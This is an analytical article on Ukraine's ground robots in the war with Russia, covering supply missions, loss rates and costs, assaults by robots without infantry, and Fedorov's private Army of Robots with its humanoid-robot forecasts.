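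The mission count is an even weaker measure of lives saved. Zelensky said in April that 22,000 missions meant that "lives were saved more than 22,000 times", as quoted in 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians Are Surrendering to Robots*. That would be true only if every supply trip on foot killed someone. The ministry was more careful in August, writing of lives "potentially saved" in *UGVs have performed over 100,000 frontline missions* (2026). But one robot load would take ten to fifteen soldiers to carry, so a single mission can keep more than one person off the road. Estimating lives saved would require knowing how often soldiers were killed on such trips and how many of the trips they would have made without robots.

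### How close is 100%?

The number of robot missions is not enough to measure progress towards Fedorov's goal for front-line logistics, because the ministry does not publish the number of supply trips made without robots. The only evidence of progress comes from individual formations' reports about themselves.

| Formation | Share of front-line supply carried by ground robots | Source |
|---|---|---|
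| 3rd Assault Brigade, July–August 2025 | about 80% | dev.ua |
| 3rd Assault Brigade, autumn 2025 | 50% | dev.ua |
| An air assault brigade, late 2025 | about 80% | dev.ua |
| 3rd Assault Brigade, 2026 report | 70% | Lowy Institute |
| Parts of the Pokrovsk sector, 2026 report | about 90% | The Insider |

None of these shares reaches 100%, and the share for the army as a whole is probably lower. The 3rd Assault Brigade earned more points for robot missions in March than any other unit, but its share fell by 30 percentage points when the weather worsened. The ground had become muddy and the brigade had too few robots, and buying more would solve only the shortage.

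The 100% goal is easier to reach if "robotic systems" includes aircraft. The 3rd Assault Brigade says that ground robots and heavy multi-rotor drones together were already meeting all the needs of its forward positions by the end of 2025. But heavy drones cannot lift things like mortars, so they cannot fully replace ground robots. The goal looks ambitious but sensible for brigades with good equipment and crews, though nobody has shown that the whole front is close to it.

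### Replacing soldiers

Brigadier General Andriy Biletskyi, who commands the 3rd Army Corps, has made the boldest estimate of how much manpower robots could save. He argues that units which use robots actively could need up to 30% fewer front-line infantry by the end of 2026, and eventually up to 80% fewer. Ukrinform reported this as a plan by the corps to replace 30% of its infantry, and The Insider as a plan by Ukraine's forces to replace up to 30% of personnel on the hardest parts of the front. Biletskyi, however, was describing what units could do, and he gave 30% as the upper limit for 2026, so the actual reduction could be much smaller.

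Soldiers who work with the robots tend to be more cautious. In *Are Robots Replacing Soldiers in Ukraine War?*, a senior operator in the Khartiia Brigade, call sign Gurni, told Zakharchenko (2026) that robots are there to reduce casualties and cannot fully replace people: "Where there is no infantry, it is not yet our territory." But the commander who sent out Dream thinks robots and drones will eventually fight alone.

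These views conflict less than they seem to. Biletskyi may be right that a brigade can keep fewer people forward to carry ammunition if robots bring it, but some of the people this frees will be needed further back as pilots and mechanics. The army as a whole then saves fewer posts than the infantry does, though the people in the remaining posts are less likely to be killed. Outsiders cannot check whether the 3rd Army Corps reached 30%, because its headcount is not public.

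### How many robots are lost

A robot commander from Khartiia said in August 2026 that ground robots near Kupiansk now last three or four missions, compared with 12 to 15 before. Mukhina (2026) reports in *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots "Persian elephants"* that he blamed FPV drones and mines. He said the army needs "Arabian steeds" instead, presumably meaning robots that are faster and harder to hit.

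If each robot lasts three or four missions, 25,000 missions a month, roughly the August total, would mean losing about 6,300 to 8,300 robots monthly. At the old rate, the loss would be 1,700 to 2,100. These numbers are an illustration, not an estimate of actual losses, because they apply one commander's figure for one sector to the entire front.

Other local figures vary widely. A company of the 92nd Assault Brigade lost two robots in 60 missions in the summer of 2025. At that rate of one in 30, Ukraine would lose only about 830 a month across the front. Near Pokrovsk, a supply robot survived two trips on average, which would mean 12,500 losses a month. Websites that count losses from published photos and videos had counted only 207 lost Ukrainian robots by April 2026. That is certainly too low, because one company of the Azov Brigade reported losing more than ten a month.

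If every robot had lasted three or four missions, the missions from January to August would have used up 28,000 to 37,000 robots. The state had contracted for about 34,000 in 2025 and the first half of 2026 together, and many of those had not arrived. By this rough estimate, the average robot must have lasted longer than those near Kupiansk, unless charities and the units themselves supplied far more than anyone has reported.

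Each supply trip costs more when a robot survives fewer missions. Gurni puts the price of a robot with its controls at about UAH 300,000 (roughly $7,000). That works out to UAH 20,000 to 25,000 per trip if the robot lasts 12 to 15 missions, and UAH 75,000 to 100,000 if it lasts three or four.

The state pays UAH 15 million to the family of a soldier who is killed, which The Insider says would buy and deploy around 35 robots. At three or four missions each, those robots would make 105 to 140 trips. If even one of those trips would otherwise have killed a soldier, the saved compensation would cover the cost of the robots, even without counting the value of the soldier's life. The harder constraint is whether factories and the Defence Procurement Agency can replace the robots fast enough.

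### Robots that steer themselves

Driving the robots also takes a lot of people's time. If the nearly five hours per trip recorded for one TerMIT were typical, October's missions would have required about 154,000 hours of driving, or the work of about 770 people each driving 200 hours a month.

In November 2026 the Argos company of the National Guard's 2nd Shostka Regiment showed a way to reduce this. Its soldiers use a laser scan to build a 3D map of a route, then let AI drive the robot along it. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*, reports that the robot covered almost 20 kilometres with no one steering. This let the crew watch for mines and Russian drones, which the Khartiia commander says are destroying robots near Kupiansk.

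Following a mapped route can work before full autonomy does because it is easier than finding a way across unknown ground. A robot that carries the map on board may also keep going through a short loss of signal. But someone has to take a scanner along the route first, and the map will not show craters or mines that appear after the scan. The operator still has to watch the trip and be ready to take over, though one person might eventually watch several robots at once.

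## Robots in assault and the plan for humanoid machines

Few of Ukraine's ground robots fight, but Fedorov's boldest claims are about the ones that do. News reports use "robot assault" for three kinds of operation. In the first, robots support infantry during an attack. In the second, robots and aerial drones attack without infantry, and soldiers move in after the fighting. In the third, a robot holds a position with no soldiers present. The third comes closest to replacing infantry, because a captured trench is worth little unless someone or something stays in it.

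### Robots alongside infantry

The 115th Brigade used an armed robot to support soldiers in Novoplatonivka, a village Russian sources had declared captured. It tested the robot's weapon at a training range and sent the machine in with an assault group, which cleared out the Russian infantry. UNITED24 Media reported this from the brigade's own account and footage, released on 1 June 2026.

Operation Vivaldi, a much larger offensive by the 3rd Army Corps, took place near Lyman in the autumn of 2026. The corps retook 176 square kilometres and captured at least 250 Russians, according to Tucha (2026) in *How "Makar" is building the NC13 ground strike drone unit*. NC13, the corps' unit for armed and exploding robots, took part, but these totals cover the whole corps and don't show how much the robots contributed.

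NC13's commander, Mykola Zinkevych, told Tucha that in nine months the unit had carried out more than 60 assault and special operations, 103 sabotage missions behind Russian lines and over 400 strikes. The unit also advertises "6,000 lives saved", which Zinkevych explained is the number of people whom robots replaced on strike missions. He said destroying a dugout takes up to eight soldiers, and NC13 sends two exploding robots instead.

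That is a count of people who did not have to go, most of whom would presumably have come back alive. It also looks high, because by his own example of eight soldiers a strike, 400 strikes would replace only 3,200 people. The unit must be counting much larger groups for some of its other operations.

### Attacks without infantry

On 20 December 2024, the Khartiia Brigade announced an attack of this kind. Its spokesperson, Volodymyr Dehtiarov, said on national television that dozens of uncrewed machines, including ground robots with machine guns, had attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, but he did not say when. The Kyiv Independent's *For first time, Ukraine attacks Russian positions using solely ground, FPV drones* relies on his account in presenting the attack as a success.

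The Wall Street Journal later described a Khartiia attack north of Kharkiv with 50 aerial drones and an unspecified number of ground robots. Its reporters watched footage supplied by Ukraine in which Russian FPV drones flew at the robots. In April 2026, 404 Media dated the attack to "December last year", which would be 2025. The brigade, area and month all match Dehtiarov's announcement, so this is probably the same attack with the wrong year. The footage supports the claim that the attack took place, but it is weaker evidence of what Khartiia gained, since troops can attack a position without capturing it.

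The 3rd Assault Brigade reported a capture in July 2025, when its robots and drones attacked a fortified tree line in Kharkiv region that infantry had not been able to reach. In the video, as the Deccan Herald describes it, one robot drove in and blew itself up while others waited. A sheet of cardboard with a message of surrender then appeared above the trench, and two Russian soldiers walked out to the Ukrainian lines. The brigade summed up the attack as "No infantry, no casualties" in a Telegram post carried by Ukrinform's *Ukrainian forces use ground robots to seize enemy position, capture Russian soldiers*. Infantry did come, but only after the Russians had surrendered and the tree line was clear, according to Euromaidan Press' *First battlefield capitulation to robots*.

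A robot platoon in an assault battalion carried out this attack. The platoon's success was one reason the brigade made it a separate unit, NC13.

Zelensky probably meant the same attack when he said in April 2026 that uncrewed platforms alone had taken an enemy position for the first time in the war. He did not name the operation. 404 Media suggested it was Khartiia's, but Zelensky also said that the occupiers had surrendered, which fits the attack with the cardboard sign much better.

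The clearing operation in Kupiansk took place in February and became public in May 2026. A special operations company of the Khartiia corps's Lava regiment attacked a building where ten Russians were holding out and killed all ten, according to the corps. The company used a ground robot together with heavy and exploding aerial drones, and published a video. Militarnyi's *Lava Regiment Carried Out Fully Robotized Operation to Eliminate Russian Forces* reports Khartiia's press service as saying that dozens of its people supported the machines, including planners, scouts, engineers and mechanics. Gwara Media reported that, according to the press service, Khartiia's units could now enter the cleared area, which left soldiers to hold the building.

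The 33rd Assault Regiment reported a similar result in July 2026. Two robots with machine guns, supported by FPV drones, attacked two houses and killed the five Russians inside. The evidence is again the unit's own statement and video.

These cases show that such attacks can work, but they are very weak evidence of how often they do, because units choose which videos to publish. The failure reported on 6 November 2026 is therefore especially informative. Russian Telegram channels said that the 3rd Army Corps had sent 28 armed robots at Russian positions near Lyman: 18 with anti-tank launchers, two with automatic grenade launchers and eight that were themselves bombs. Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* attributes to the Russian side both these numbers and the claim that the attack was repelled.

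Matusiak (2026), in *Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов* on the Ukrainian news site 24 Kanal, reports that the Israeli military commentator Igal Levin was the first to draw attention to the footage. Matusiak adds that no Ukrainian infantry took part, and that the Russians say they stopped the robots with FPV drones and air-dropped bombs. The corps does not seem to have confirmed the figures. There was evidently a large robot attack, and it probably failed, but the exact number of machines comes from Russian sources, which had a reason to exaggerate the attack's size.

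Matusiak argues that the real victory was the precedent and the absence of Ukrainian casualties. Calling a failed attack a victory is a stretch, but the point about casualties is fair. At UAH 300,000 each, the price of a basic robot, losing all 28 would have cost UAH 8.4 million, little more than half the compensation the state pays for one dead soldier. Armed robots probably cost more, but even at a considerably higher price, the total would be less than that compensation.

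Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, expects the defeat to matter little, since Ukrainian factories make enough robots for the army to try again and perhaps succeed. That is possible, but most of those robots are for supply, and Russia can also build more FPV drones. Matusiak identifies terrain as another limit. Hills and vegetation make radio control harder for a ground robot than for an aircraft, so large attacks will need links that resist jamming or more onboard autonomy.

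Matusiak also calls this the first assault in history by robots alone, but the word "first" has been somewhat overused. The Kyiv Independent used it for Lyptsi, the 3rd Assault Brigade for its prisoners in July 2025, and Zelensky in April 2026. The Lowy Institute thinks that three Russians who surrendered near Lyman in January 2026 were likely the first soldiers to surrender to a ground robot, although the brigade had taken its two prisoners half a year earlier.

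### Holding ground alone

In one prominent case, Zinkevych says his soldiers held a position for 45 days in 2025 with a single robot armed with a machine gun. Nobody had to sit in the trench, although people elsewhere had to operate and maintain the robot.

This is the best evidence for Fedorov's idea that sensors, drones and automatic turrets could replace most front-line infantry. It also counts against Tollast's prediction that robots will struggle to hold territory. But the evidence covers only one position, and the account comes from the unit that carried out the defence. A success rate for such defences, even an ordinary one, would be stronger evidence, but no one has published one.

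### Who decides to fire

Mukhina reports that units under the Ukrainian soldier Oleksandr Yabchanka have used robotic machine-gun turrets since 2024. A human operator picks the target and aims the gun with a tablet.

Fedorov does not seem to have said who must authorise fire from a ground robot, or whether a soldier should always have to. His comments have been about autonomous weapons in general, and mostly aircraft. In July 2026 he told Kramer about a drone that chooses its own targets with no radio connection to a pilot. Ukraine had tested it in strikes on Russian-occupied Crimea but was not yet mass-producing it. He presented this as progress, so he probably would not want to forbid the same thing on the ground, though that is an inference. Choosing targets is harder for a ground robot near the front than for a drone over Crimea, because Ukrainian soldiers, surrendering Russians and civilians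 may all be close by. The two men with the cardboard sign survived because someone was watching and could hold the other robots back.

### The company and the private Army of Robots

In the same interview, Fedorov said that if he went into business, he would choose a company working on something like lasers, very cheap missiles or humanoid combat robots. About a month later, on 1 September 2026, he announced his own defence company. Its first key investor is Alex Karp, chief executive of the American data-analysis company Palantir. Its stated aim is to strengthen Ukraine and develop defence technology that makes the world safer, according to Radio Svoboda's *Ексміністр Федоров оголосив про запуск оборонної компанії* (2026).

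On 26 September, at the IT Arena conference in Lviv, Fedorov launched the private Army of Robots. He described it as an ecosystem that will invest in defence technology firms, start its own projects, test products with the military and expand whatever works. YAC News' *Fedorov, architect of Ukraine's Army of Drones, launches an Army of Robots* (2026) reports that the Army of Robots is a network of private firms linked to the company Karp is backing, and that it began recruiting engineers and companies in Ukraine and the West the same day.

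Fedorov compares the venture to the Army of Drones, but that was a state project, and the state could buy what manufacturers made. A private network can pay for development but cannot give the army a procurement budget. Robot makers can struggle without state orders, as Tencore did in its early years.

### Two forecasts

Fedorov attached two dated forecasts to the launch, both reported by YAC News:

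| Forecast | Deadline given | Due |
|---|---|---|
| A humanoid robot strikes its first Russian soldier | six months | late March 2027 |
| Ukrainian forces take a Russian position using robots and drones under shared algorithms, with no infantry in the assault | 12 months | late September 2027 |

These are more useful than most of his earlier promises because they have deadlines. Neither deadline has passed.

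According to the 3rd Assault Brigade, Ukraine already used robots to take a position without infantry in the fighting in July 2025, more than two years before the forecast's deadline. The forecast adds "shared algorithms". In 2025 people steered and coordinated the machines, whereas Fedorov appears to want software to do at least some of the coordinating.

Fedorov has not said how much the robots must do on their own. If operators still drive each robot and a program merely shows them all the same map, Ukraine could fulfill the forecast by repeating what it did in 2025. If the machines have to divide up the work and react to the defenders themselves, it would be a real advance. Fedorov has also not said whether soldiers may walk in afterwards. For a fair test, he would have to settle both points before the attack.

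The forecast for humanoid robots is clearer, but the first jobs Fedorov plans for them do not involve striking anyone.

### A robot to reload the machine gun

The Defence Ministry and Brave1 held a grant competition for humanoid robots in mid-2026. In the video Fedorov showed in Lviv, humanoid robots evacuated the wounded, delivered ammunition, cleared mines and scouted dangerous areas, according to Vorobiova (2026) in *Федоров представил "Армию роботов"*, published in the Ukrainian magazine Focus.

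Four days later he described a much more modest machine to Forbes Ukraine. He said it was more accurately called a "humanoid-like" robot, which would do specific infantry jobs. It could reload a machine gun, replace sensor batteries and launch drones. InternetUA's summary of the interview quotes him as wanting to move from the humanoids seen in the United States to simple models that can be produced in quantity.

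These are sensible jobs to start with. An armed robot can stay in a trench for weeks, but it runs out of ammunition, and guns and batteries are made for human hands. A machine that could reload the gun would remove one reason for a soldier to go there. It would also be less exposed than a supply robot, because it could stay under cover instead of driving back and forth.

The price is a bigger obstacle. Fedorov said such machines now cost $40,000 to $70,000 and would have to cost $10,000 to $20,000 for large-scale use. The headline of *Ukraine's former defense minister, dismissed suddenly, has announced Army of Robots* (Mukhina, 2026) gives only the lower end of that target. Fedorov put the need at tens of thousands of robots. Twenty thousand would cost $800 million to $1.4 billion at today's prices and $200 million to $400 million at the prices he wants.

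Even then a humanoid would cost more than a basic tracked robot, at about $7,000. To justify the extra cost, it would have to do things that tracks and a flat platform cannot. If a tracked robot with an arm can change a battery, there is little reason to buy a humanoid.

The Ukrainian army's robot dogs got stuck in mud and could not hide from drones, according to Euromaidan Press' *Forbes: Ukraine's robot dogs failed the war test*. A two-legged robot would face the same problems and would also have to balance while carrying a load. These problems matter less for a robot that stands in a dugout than for the ones in the Lviv video, which were carrying wounded soldiers.

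Fedorov promised a first prototype within about a month of the interview, so around the end of October 2026. He said his team would properly understand its problems with components only then. The team was also looking at a company with a basic working product that it might be able to mass-produce. That timetable would leave about five months between the prototype and the deadline for a humanoid to strike a Russian soldier. Someone could perhaps stage such a strike by putting a gun in a robot's hands for one video. But a humanoid that is useful in combat by March looks unlikely, since Fedorov himself describes development as gradual, starting with simple tasks.

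### Objections to the venture

InformNapalm, a Ukrainian group that investigates Russia's military from open sources, responded to the launch by pointing out that people have to charge, repair, program and arm robots, and recover damaged ones. It proposed measuring how many hours of human work in the kill zone the machines replace and how many people in the rear it takes to support them.

Khartiia's operation in Kupiansk shows why both matter. It hardly saved labour, since dozens of people worked to kill ten Russians, but none of those people had to storm the building. Fedorov's case for robots is that they save lives, and the labour they require does not refute it. That labour is evidence against the idea that robots will solve Ukraine's shortage of soldiers. InformNapalm's measure would be a better guide than NC13's "lives saved" or the ministry's mission count, and the army could probably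 calculate it from records it already keeps.

The group also warned that a more robotic army has more to lose from hacking. A bill to create Ukrainian cyber forces passed its first reading in October 2025 but had still not had its second in September 2026.

Karp's involvement raised a different concern. Gonzalez (2026) wrote in *Ukrainian ex-defense minister launches Palantir-backed military tech firm* that the company could alienate Ukraine's European backers, since Fedorov's expertise was now likely to go to American firms. Fedorov said in Lviv that the work needs "Western capital, the best engineers in the world and private initiatives", but this general argument for foreign money doesn't address the European concern. He also plans to invest in Ukrainian firms and test their products with Ukrainian units, so some of the knowledge and money should go to Ukraine.

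His commercial stake is the more serious problem. Fedorov, who blamed his dismissal partly on lobbyists for arms contractors, is now building an arms company. He knows the ministry's plans and the people who buy its robots, and he helped design the system units use to order them. None of this shows that he has done anything improper. But when he says the army needs tens of thousands of humanoid-like robots, he is now also describing the market for a product he hopes to sell and making a pitch to investors.

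The Defence Procurement Agency's new tender rules offer some protection against favouritism, but the agency wrote them for supply and strike robots and would have to extend them to humanoids.
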